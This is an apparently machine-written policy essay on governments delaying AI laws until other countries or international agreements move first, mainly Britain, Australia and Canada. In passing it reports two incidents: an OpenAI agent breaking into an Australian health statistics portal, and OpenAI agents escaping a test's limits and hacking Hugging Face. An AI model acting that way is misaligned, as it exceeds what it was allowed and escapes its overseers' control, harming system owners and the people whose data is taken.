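# Waiting for Other Countries to Move First on AI Rules

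## What counts as waiting for others

Many governments say artificial intelligence (AI) will need binding rules, but put them off until another country acts or there is an international agreement. Britain is a recent case. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) was "not something any one country could pass a law for", as Faisal reported in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026). Reynolds said American companies build the best models first and Chinese companies follow after a lag. A country that legislated on its own might lose access to the best models.

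He used the same argument against a narrower proposal, a legal duty on developers to let outsiders test a model before release. Officials also fear that if Britain creates a regulator, its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, could lose early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). The government prefers common international safeguards. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, where it plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026).

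### Four tests

A government is waiting for others if four things are true of it:

1. It accepts that it will, or may, need a binding rule.
2. It postpones the rule.
3. It names what it is waiting for, either an event or a move by another actor.
4. It would act if that event happened.

A government is waiting for others if it sees the need for a rule and names the event abroad after which it will adopt one. If it names no event, it is delaying, and outsiders can't tell when the rule is overdue. "Once there is international consensus" hardly counts as a named event, because no one could say what day it happened.

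Whether a government would really act is the hardest of these to check, because it hasn't happened yet. A draft bill or a promised date is some evidence, and so is the government's reason for waiting. The promise to follow other countries at least makes sense if that reason would no longer apply once they moved. Otherwise, the government has some other objection, whatever it says about timing.

Reynolds's government accepts the need for rules, since it is asking other countries to agree on them, but it has postponed a statute while it seeks a G20 agreement. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that the AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It is less clear what Britain would do after a G20 agreement. The access argument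 would favour legislating, because developers would have little reason to withhold models from Britain over a duty they face everywhere. But the agreement could be voluntary, leaving Parliament no statute to pass. Business Quarter notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also left open introducing protections before the talks finish. Britain is therefore waiting for others, but less strictly than the minister's words imply.

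### Positions that resemble waiting

A government that rejects regulation on principle, because it thinks a rule would do harm whoever else adopted it, is not waiting for others. US federal policy in 2025 comes closest to this position. Whittaker notes in *AI Policy*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, that the federal government shifted toward deregulation after the revocation of the Biden-era executive order on AI. It is not an exact fit, because by September 2026 the White House was aiming for light-touch national standards, according to Chee (2026) in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, and so objected to heavy rules more than to all rules. But neither Whittaker nor Chee describes a US offer to follow if other countries legislate first, which waiting would require.

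Until late 2026, Australia's position was that existing law, with repairs, would be enough. In September 2024 its government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, with a single AI act as one way of imposing them. On 2 December 2025 it chose a National AI Plan instead and began updating existing laws, according to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, a University of Zurich database. In *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised targeted new laws "where needed". A government that takes this view fills gaps as it finds them and does not wait for other countries. The British position overlaps with this one because Reynolds also said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight, as EconoTimes reported in *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The two positions differ in whether the government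 admits that existing law leaves a gap.

Australia later changed its mind because of an incident at home. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, got into a government health statistics portal and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the government in September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and standards set in law for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

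Some countries lack the capacity to legislate, or to make a law work once they have it. Brazil is a partial example. It was able to draft a comprehensive AI bill, which its Senate approved in December 2024, but critics cited by the AI Policy Observatory doubt that the law would be effective. The EU law it follows is accompanied by a set of other digital statutes that Brazil does not have, and another country's decision to legislate would not provide them. From outside, incapacity is easy to mistake for waiting. *Parliamentary actions on AI policy*, from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a body of national parliaments, reports parliamentary action on AI in 68 countries. The rest may lack staff, lack interest, or have decided to let others go first.

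Passing a law with a delayed start date is also different from waiting for others, because the legislature has already committed itself. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and gave systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, reports that a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium two days before the law took effect. That would also have been a delay rather than waiting for others, because it would have ended on a set date whatever other countries did. When the EU postponed part of its AI Act in 2026, it chose a date over a condition. The European Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to readiness, but the final text sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus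 on AI* (2026).

### Who had legislated by December 2026

| Position | Jurisdictions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Binding AI rules in force | European Union (AI Act, in stages since August 2024); China (several regulations on data, content labelling and the protection of minors); Vietnam | AI Policy Observatory; Chee; Kashyap |
| Dedicated national AI law passed in 2025 | Italy, Japan, South Korea | Whittaker |
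| Law passed, then partly postponed or cut back | European Union (duties on high-risk systems); Colorado | A&O Shearman; Chee |
| Voluntary commitments, alongside sector rules | Britain, Singapore | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee; Chee |
| No national AI law, but many state laws | United States | Chee; Whittaker |
| Frontier AI law announced, not introduced | Australia | The New Indian Express |
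| Bill before the legislature in June 2025 | Brazil, Colombia | AI Policy Observatory |

The EU appears twice because it postponed only part of its law. It moved the start of duties on AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure from August 2026 to December 2027, but The National Law Review warns companies against treating the change as a broad pause. The same amendment banned two more practices from 2 December 2026. Simpson, in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, calls the passage of the AI Act in 2024 a high-water mark and sees a later trend towards softer limits in the name of competition. A government that waits to see what Europe does is therefore waiting on rules that are still changing.

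Waiting for the United States is also ambiguous. The country has no national AI law, but by Whittaker's account it passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other member of the G20. State legislatures passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. Whether the United States has acted depends on whether one means Congress or the states, and whether a set of narrow laws counts.

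A law in force may also be weak on enforcement. Before its AI law took effect, Vietnam had a Law on Digital Technology Industry, which regulates AI among other things and took effect at the beginning of 2026. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a ranking of 178 countries, credits that law for labelling deepfakes and distinguishing levels of risk, but finds no mention of consequences for breaking it.

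In Britain, the pressure for a statute comes from Parliament. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, 2026) lists the Commons committee's call for an AI Safety and Security Bill among the main events of November. The committee counted ten gaps in the existing arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to access a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

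Albanese has called Australia "the first mover in this space". Strictly, a first mover is the jurisdiction that adopts a binding rule before comparable ones do, and Australia had adopted none by early December. Albanese had earlier promised to bring AI legislation to parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Australia could still withdraw that promise until a bill passes.

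### Rules for developers and rules for users

An AI rule can apply to the company that develops a system or to the organisation that uses it, such as a bank scoring loan applicants or an employer sorting job applications. EU law calls developers "providers" and users "deployers", as Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Deployers are mostly institutions, not individual chatbot users.

Australia's proposals apply to AI developers. White writes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would have to secure their models during development and deployment, submit them to outside evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A rule for users might instead require a bank to test a credit-scoring system on its own customers, keep records of the results and have a person review refusals.

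The case for waiting is much stronger for rules on developers, mainly because most of the leading ones have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Britain can still set conditions for selling a model in Britain. The EU's AI Act does this for its own market, and applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on it, as Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). But a company that dislikes Britain's conditions can stay out, and British organisations mostly get advanced AI through foreign software subscriptions and cloud services. A bank with British customers cannot avoid a British rule so easily. Its regulator already supervises it, and the rule protects those customers whether or not other countries have the same one.

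The rules also protect against different kinds of harm. If a hospital misuses a diagnostic system, the harm falls mainly on its own patients, and a national rule can bind the hospital. But a dangerous model can do harm in a country where nobody has bought it. The agent that entered the Australian portal, for example, did not need an Australian customer to do so. A country that sets conditions of sale has some influence over a developer that does business there, but none over one that does not care about its market.

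The two kinds of rule partly overlap. Kashyap argues that judging a high-risk system takes evidence from both the supplier and the institution that uses it. A hospital can therefore need test results from a foreign developer to meet its own legal duty, and the developer may refuse to provide them. Even so, Reynolds's argument about testing a frontier model does not apply in the same way to checking how a British bank uses one. The developers' location is therefore not a sufficient reason for a government to have no AI law at all.

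It may also have claimed too much about developers. Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Albanese accepted that no government could pause AI, but his conclusion differed from Reynolds's. He said in a 2026 speech, held in the government's PM Transcripts archive, that "the fact that we cannot stop change, does not render us powerless".

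### What a country gets by going alone

The basic disagreement between Reynolds and Albanese is about the lone mover's payoff. This is the net change in a country's position if it adopts a rule that no country has yet and the others stay as they were.

Australia's gains would include faster warning of incidents. It learned of the June breach about three months late, and a duty to report incidents promptly would help it even if no other country had one. Its losses might include models that developers decide not to offer there, or investment that goes elsewhere. In Britain, both sides of the argument appeal to much the same economic benefit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, and argues that people must trust the technology before the country can get the full benefit. On that view safety rules help to secure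 the money, whereas Reynolds thinks a rule could put it at risk by cutting British firms off from the models that would generate it.

A rule's drawbacks support waiting for other countries only if they fall on a country because it acts alone. The loss of access is one such drawback, because it should shrink as more countries adopt the rule and a developer has fewer places left to sell without it. A regulator's salaries and a company's paperwork cost roughly the same whether one country has the rule or fifty do. If those costs are too high, that is a reason to write a cheaper rule or to have none. When the drawbacks of acting alone would leave each country worse off, although all would gain by acting together, mutual waiting becomes a game theory problem.

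Whether a country gains from moving first depends on the country and the rule. Britain may well gain from regulating its banks' use of AI before other countries do, but lose from being first to require tests of American models. The predicted loss is a guess about how a handful of companies would behave. Reynolds himself said the challenge would come "if" a legal step led to lost access. If Australia's parliament passes its standards, they would show whether developers withhold frontier models from a mid-sized market that regulates them.

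## The reasons governments give for waiting

Governments that put off AI rules give five kinds of reason. They say that they know too little yet, that acting alone would drive away investment or products, that a small market should adopt whatever the larger ones settle on, that acting alone would provoke retaliation or loss of access, or that it would achieve nothing. Each is a claim about the lone mover's payoff, which has three parts:

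payoff = B − C − P

B is the benefit a country gets from the rule while no other country has it. C is the cost the country would bear even if every country had the same rule. P is the first-mover penalty, the cost the country bears only because others have not adopted the rule. A government that says it knows too little to act cannot yet estimate these quantities. One that fears losing investment, diverging from larger markets or provoking retaliation expects P to be large. One that thinks the rule would achieve nothing if adopted alone expects B to stay near zero until others join.

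### Governments know too little yet

A government gives a learning reason for waiting when it says it lacks information that would change whether it adopts a rule or what the rule requires. Waiting makes sense if it will provide that information and do less harm than a mistaken rule would. The reason fails if nobody is collecting the information, if the government already has it, or if the rule would provide it sooner, as a duty to report incidents would.

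The most specific example is Australian and concerns copyright. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) leaving copyright law alone for three years. During that time, officials would monitor whether a market develops for licensing open web material to AI developers, whether AI reduces creators' royalties, and how overseas courts limit exceptions such as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Foreign rulings matter because most training takes place abroad, where Australian law does not apply.

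The three years end in late 2028, but the Commission was vaguer about what happens then, saying only that the government "could" set up an independent review if the issues remained. The review might also loosen the law for AI developers, so this is a case of waiting to change a rule, not necessarily to impose one. The government has already rejected one way of loosening it, an exception for text and data mining, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

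Australia's National AI Plan gives the need to understand AI better as a reason for waiting. The department promised to deal with problems when they appeared and to adjust as it learned more about the technology's strengths and limits, but it did not say how much understanding would be enough.

Australia's efforts to learn were uneven. The Productivity Commission counted three completed reviews of how existing law applies to AI, by the health department, the medicines regulator and the Treasury. But the government scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts, and its AI Safety Institute was still recruiting in March 2026, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026). *Australia's plan for AI* (Australian Government) reports that the institute has since begun testing advanced systems. The government changed course in November 2026 after the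 breach of its health statistics portal, a kind of event the plan had not named as a trigger.

New Zealand first set a date for its next step on AI, then replaced it with an open-ended condition. In July 2023 its Cabinet told officials to report by early 2024 on an AI work programme that would take the international policy environment into account. The Cabinet minute appears in *Additional Item* (2023), published by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). After a change of government, the technology minister Judith Collins proposed a lighter approach in a Cabinet paper, MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She warned that rules based on "speculated harms" could be too broad and hurt productivity, and wanted regulation only to unlock innovation or address "acute risks", a term she did not define.

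The Privacy Commissioner's reason for waiting to learn more, recorded in the same paper, is better because it is tied to a specific question and a decision that depends on the answer. He agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law, but he wanted officials to work out quickly how existing law applies to AI, to see whether that law needed strengthening.

### Investment or products would go elsewhere

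A government may wait because it expects companies to invest or sell less in the country if its rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Only losses caused by that difference count. They justify delay if they outweigh the protection the rule would give and would shrink as other countries adopted the same rule. Evidence that companies keep investing and selling in comparable places that already have the rule would refute this reason.

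Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told The Logic (2025) that Canada "can't regulate alone to stifle innovation", though he also rejected having no regulation. *AI Governance at Last?*, by the law firm BD&P, finds the same concern in Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026, which it reads as avoiding rules burdensome enough to discourage investment. But Schmitz (2026) reports in *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming* that the strategy also promises new legislation over five years. In Canada, then, the fear of losing investment has been used to argue more for a light law than for no law.

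Companies also dislike not knowing what the law will be, and several told the Productivity Commission so. The AIIA, a technology industry association, said unfinished legislation was producing a "wait-and-see" effect that dampened investment. The software company MYOB wanted to know when the proposed guardrails might arrive and who would be legally responsible. Montu, a healthcare company, feared regulatory overreach but added that the absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

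The Commission took this as support for relying on existing law, which companies already know, rather than a new law that courts would have to test. This is a fair argument for deciding against a new statute but a poor one for postponing the decision, because a government that says it may regulate at some unstated date prolongs the uncertainty these companies complained about. Concern about investment therefore supports waiting only if a rule would deter more investment than the continuing possibility of one.

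Going without an AI law has not been enough to make companies adopt the technology. In New Zealand, 49% of 200 senior business leaders surveyed in 2023 either had not yet adopted AI or did not plan to, according to Collins's paper. She listed regulatory uncertainty as one cause, along with a lack of skills, strategy and data, and the cost of the systems. Australia's Productivity Commission found that businesses there seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than their foreign peers, but was unsure how much policy had to do with it. These figures suggest that the lack of a rule matters less to investors than the investment argument implies, though they do not refute that argument, because a strict law might have slowed adoption further.

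New Zealand's 2025 strategy is also based on competitiveness, but the government has chosen to rely on existing law rather than hold back a new rule until some later event. The strategy's introduction, MBIE's *Foreword from the Minister of Science, Innovation & Technology*, presents AI as essential for staying competitive and attracting talent. In MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the government promises to remove unwanted legal barriers and give guidance within the existing legal framework.

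### A small market should follow the larger ones

Some governments are willing to accept roughly whatever rule the larger markets adopt, so they postpone their own until those markets have settled on one. Acting earlier could leave local companies complying with two sets of rules, or force parliament to rewrite its law. This justifies delay only if the larger markets are converging and will settle soon enough that the harm in the meantime is tolerable. A government that still waits after they have settled has some other reason.

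The Productivity Commission thought Australia had good reasons to be a "regulation taker". The country imports much of its AI, and most of its own producers want to sell abroad, so rules that match international standards save both groups money. But when the Commission looked at the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it found no standard to match:

| AI-specific law, December 2025 | Share of OECD economic output |
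|---|---|
| None in force | 49% |
| Narrow | 16% |
| Broad | 35% |

These shares depend on how one counts. The Commission classified each American state's output by that state's own law, so the many states without one add a great deal to the first row. By number of countries, 23 of the 38 had a broad law, but 22 of those were EU members sharing a single act, and the other was South Korea. A small country could reasonably conclude either that most of its peers had legislated or that Europe had legislated and the United States had not. For its companies, where they buy their AI and where they sell their products matters more.

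The Commission wanted Australia to take part in international forums and to add as little as possible to what the major economies require. A government can do both while legislating, and the Commission did not advise waiting for a consensus. Australia announced its standards for frontier developers in November 2026 even though the United States still had no national AI law.

Collins hoped that international discussions would help New Zealand become a "fast follower". She wrote in the MBIE paper that any regulation should "draw on international actions", but she did not say which country's actions, or how many countries would have to act. She proposed following only the OECD's AI Principles straight away. These are a set of values, such as transparency and accountability, that nobody enforces. New Zealand could adopt them without passing any law, and so keep up with its partners on principles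 without making progress towards a binding rule.

### Others would retaliate or withhold access

One reason governments give for waiting is that others might retaliate against a rule. A foreign government might impose tariffs, or a developer might withhold its models to discourage other countries from copying the law. This differs from a company leaving because compliance costs too much. A cheaper rule would bring that company back, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the precedent. The clearest official example is Britain's fear of losing early access to American models.

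The threat of losing access justifies delay only if somebody can carry it out and expects to gain more from doing so than they would lose in sales and goodwill. They must also be less likely to punish a group of countries than a single one, because otherwise waiting for others to join would not make a country safer. The best evidence against the threat would be a similar country that adopted the rule and kept its access.

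Fear of Washington would explain the timing of Canada's new approach to AI, but Solomon gave other reasons for it. paNOW, a Canadian news site, traces a worldwide change in attitudes to a speech in Paris in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked AI regulation. A month later Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as Canada's prime minister and signalled the new approach. The change of prime minister would also explain the timing.

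Australia also had a planned technology deal with the United States to lose. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the two countries had agreed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI and quantum technology. The department did not suggest that regulation would endanger the deal, and less than a year later the government announced rules that would apply to American developers.

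### A rule in one country would achieve nothing

One reason for waiting is that a rule may achieve nothing unless other countries adopt it too. This argument is about the rule's benefit, so it can hold even if the country would lose no investment and face no retaliation. It holds only if the source of the harm is beyond the country's reach and the rule would neither change what happens there nor protect people at home. If a national rule would bring residents any worthwhile benefit, the argument fails.

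Solomon came close to this reason in his first speech as minister, in June 2025. He said constraints on AI had not worked internationally because there were "lots of leakages" and neither the United States nor China wanted any. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* reports him saying that Canada would not go it alone because that was a "waste of time". BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* gives a fuller quotation, in which the waste of time was consulting 5,000 people, studying best practice around the world and then devising a purely Canadian solution. That is partly a complaint about a slow procedure, and it leaves open whether a quicker Canadian law would work.

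This was still a large change from the Trudeau government, whose industry minister had talked of Canada becoming the first country to legislate on AI, according to paNOW. That government introduced its bill, C-27, in June 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished bills. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws* reports that Solomon later said he would not revive the AI part of the bill but would introduce other legislation.

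By November 2026, Solomon was treating domestic AI rules as a separate matter. He had introduced legislation to let people have their data deleted and deepfakes taken down, and to stop surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set prices. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that he also promised a digital regulator with "teeth" and pointed out that nobody can sell an AI medical device in Canada without approval. These measures protect Canadians whatever the United States and China do, and by introducing them Solomon accepted that a national AI rule can be worth having.

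Solomon treated frontier models differently. He and Carney want a Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing these models, releasing them and reporting incidents. Solomon raised the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). When a reporter asked the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to his domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026).

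How much a country can achieve by regulating frontier models alone depends on the rule. At a meeting of AI policy specialists in Ottawa, one unnamed participant argued that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in AI development. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the meeting favoured a coalition of "middle powers". The participant's argument is plausible for a pause, since the leading developers are elsewhere. It is much less plausible for incident reporting, which Solomon has also assigned to the board, because Canada, like Australia, would get earlier warnings if it had its own reporting requirement.

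A board would not necessarily produce a law, either. According to an OpenAI executive cited by The Logic, Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis. That body coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind its members, so its recommendations take effect only when members write them into their own rules. If the new board worked the same way, Canada would still need a statute to compel developers to do anything, and Solomon has not promised one.

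### What each government is waiting for

The table covers only texts in which a government or its official adviser makes a decision depend on something that has not happened yet.

| Text | Date | What it awaits | Whose move | Can anyone check the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Cabinet minute (MBIE) | July 2023 | A report on an AI work programme | New Zealand officials | Yes, it was due by early 2024 |
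| New Zealand Cabinet paper (MBIE) | June 2024 | Acute risks, or a need to unlock innovation | Nobody in particular | No, it sets no threshold |
| Canadian minister's speech (Global News) | June 2025 | Other countries willing to accept constraints | Mainly the United States and China | Hardly, he named no act that would count |
| Australia's National AI Plan (Department of Industry, Science and Resources) | December 2025 | Better understanding of AI | The Australian government | No |
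| Advice on AI-specific law in Australia (Productivity Commission) | December 2025 | Reviews of gaps in existing law, then repairs | Australian agencies | Partly, the reviews are public but have no deadline |
| Advice on copyright in Australia (Productivity Commission) | December 2025 | Three years of evidence | Licensing markets and overseas courts | Yes, but it leads only to a possible review |
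| Canadian proposal for a Technology Stability Board (Jäger) | September to November 2026 | An international board | G7 and other governments | Yes for the board, no for any law after it |

Two of these positions had changed by late 2026. Australia had dropped the approach in its plan and promised binding standards for frontier developers, and Canada had begun to legislate on harms at home while seeking an agreement on frontier models.

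The conditions with dates are a report that New Zealand's own officials had to write and a monitoring period that Australia can run by itself. Conditions that depend on other governments are vague, and none of these texts names a foreign law or treaty whose adoption would commit the government to legislate. For example, Solomon has not promised that Canada would follow if the US Congress passed a frontier AI statute next year. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the 2026 strategy from the federal industry department (ISED), is just as open-ended, committing the government to adapt "as the world changes".

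### A mixed case: Australia's mandatory guardrails

When Australia published its national AI plan in December 2025, it was unclear whether the government had postponed or abandoned its ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Johnson (2025) wrote that the government had "dumped" them, though the article is titled *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. The Productivity Commission's advice is also hard to classify, because it gives learning as a reason to wait but also discusses competitiveness.

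One reason governments give for waiting is that agencies should find out where existing law fails to deal with AI before anyone writes a new law. The Commission had already advised pausing the guardrails in its interim report of August 2025, Capital Brief reported. It also warned that burdensome rules stifle innovation, citing research on the cost of Europe's data protection law, and agreed with the bank Westpac that they would hinder "Australia's ability to compete internationally".

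The Commission's case for waiting depends more on the need to learn whether other laws can prevent the harms than on competitiveness. If the agencies finished their reviews and found a serious harm that neither an amended law nor a new technology-neutral law (one that applies whatever tool a person uses) could prevent, the Commission's recommendation would allow an AI-specific rule, whether or not any other country had one. If every large economy adopted the guardrails tomorrow, with the Australian reviews still unfinished, most of the worry about competitiveness would disappear. The Commission would still object, because the guardrails might duplicate duties that Australian regulators already impose, for example on medical devices. Learning is therefore a genuine reason to wait, and Australia can do it without any foreign government acting.

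A lack of information does not fully explain why the Commission calls AI-specific law a "last resort", because that alone would be no reason to rank it below every alternative. The Commission argues that such laws go out of date, leave loopholes for people who do the same harm by other means, and discourage new technology even where the old kind is just as harmful. It also complains that the guardrails regulate processes instead of outcomes and might treat ordinary chatbots as high-risk. Few of these objections depend on what the reviews find, so a government that followed the advice could complete every review and still be reluctant to legislate.

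The people who gave evidence to the inquiry divided roughly by interest. Business groups generally wanted to delay mandatory rules until the reviews were complete, while unions and child-safety organisations were among those who wanted dedicated legislation sooner. Even so, waiting in order to learn need not be a pretext. The Commission asked agencies to begin any missing reviews immediately and the government to publish the results, though it set no deadline. It had little reason to make these requests if it only wanted delay.

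To avoid most of the delay, the Human Technology Institute proposed a quick, high-level review while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission replied that the guardrails, as proposed in 2024, would still have been designed without knowledge of the gaps. This is a good objection to passing the 2024 version unchanged, but it does not show why officials could not have kept drafting and revised the text as each review came in.

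## Britain from 2023 to 2026: how the condition for acting changed

Three successive British prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have put off a general AI law. Their governments at first wanted experience at home before acting, then a better understanding of the risks, and most recently an agreement abroad. Ministers stated most of this publicly, so readers can check whether each condition was met and what the government did next.

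### Sunak's government wanted to learn first

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision, and asked existing regulators to apply them without any new legal duty. The government expected that, after a trial period, it would legislate to make regulators take the principles into account, unless they were managing well without a law. Its decision to legislate therefore depended on experience in Britain, not on action by other countries.

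In February 2024, the government set a broader condition in its response to the consultation on the white paper. It now held that every country would eventually need AI laws, but only once understanding of the risks had matured. It would consider binding rules for frontier models if voluntary measures and existing powers proved inadequate and it could write rules that did not hold back innovation too much.

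The government did not define a mature understanding or name anyone to judge when Britain had one. In November 2023 it had set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which could build that understanding by testing models. The government lost the July 2024 election before it had to decide whether the institute had learned enough. Sunak still seems wary of a law. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the House of Lords in June 2026 that he had just advised caution about Britain moving first.

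### Labour promised a law, then delayed it

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, Starmer's new government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The promise did not depend on other countries. Its wording allowed for delay, but the only visible obstacle was writing the bill.

In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. No policy document set alignment as a condition, so it is unclear which American decision would have allowed the bill to proceed. A witness later told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights of rumours that the consultation on the bill had been delayed until the new year. In June 2026 Alexander was still asking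 when the consultation would start.

By then the government had begun to describe the existing system as adequate for most purposes. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that regulators mostly check whether a system complies with the law after its release, while AISI assesses the largest models beforehand (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He admitted that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act. The government was already seeking powers to close that gap through a bill on crime and policing, without waiting for another country to regulate chatbots first.

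The King's Speech of 2026 contained no AI regulation bill. When the Lords debated the omission on 4 June, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes criticised a "wait-and-see" approach that left jobseekers and benefit claimants unprotected. The Labour peer Lord Watson asked why ministers had dropped the 2024 commitment in favour of regulating AI at the point of use.

That same week President Trump had issued an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release, which affected what the reported wish to align with him would require. Alexander said the order compelled developers to submit their models. Lord Taylor of Warwick took it to be voluntary and wanted a compulsory British version. Britain was already aligned if Taylor was right, because AISI also tests models by agreement. But if Alexander was right, the United States had gone further than Britain, and aligning with it had become a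 reason to legislate.

### Three positions in one autumn

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. That month several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), but he did not commit to any of them or name a condition for acting.

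On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a dedicated AI bill. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described a "patchy and confused" set of laws, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee wanted a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and more responsibility for developers, who can often pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). If he is right, Britain has no finished foreign law to wait for and copy.

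Many of the committee's examples concern British institutions, such as the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. Parliament can regulate how prisons use software regardless of what the United States does. The government replied on 20 November, six days after the deadline, and emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This argument for relying on existing law would be just as strong if every other country had an AI act.

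Narayan had meanwhile offered a different reason for not legislating on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses human abilities. At Labour's party conference he said Britain had in effect already banned it, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual result is a lawsuit from the owners rather than a ban on training. Such a ban also would not protect Britain from a system built elsewhere.

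### Burnham put a G20 agreement first

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was near a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. He had just received a letter from AISI, whose leaders believed, though with much uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). If so, the February 2024 condition is dangerous, because by the time the government understood this risk well, it might be too late for a law to help.

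Burnham proposed four principles:

- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that he offered these as the start of a conversation, not as a draft law. He wants the G20 to adopt them as the Manchester Compact at its summit in November 2027. Business Quarter reported that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

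This condition is better than the earlier ones in one respect, because the summit has a date. But Burnham did not say what Britain would do if the talks failed, and they may well fail. The G20 works by consensus, and Washington planned to press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026) in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*. In September, Trump told a United Nations meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, and hours later Burnham called for a single set of global standards at the same meeting, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

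The timetable also fits poorly with Burnham's own account of the danger. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had suffered such an attack three days before he spoke. He conceded that governments might need safeguards before the summit. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timetable could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

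### The loss-of-access argument

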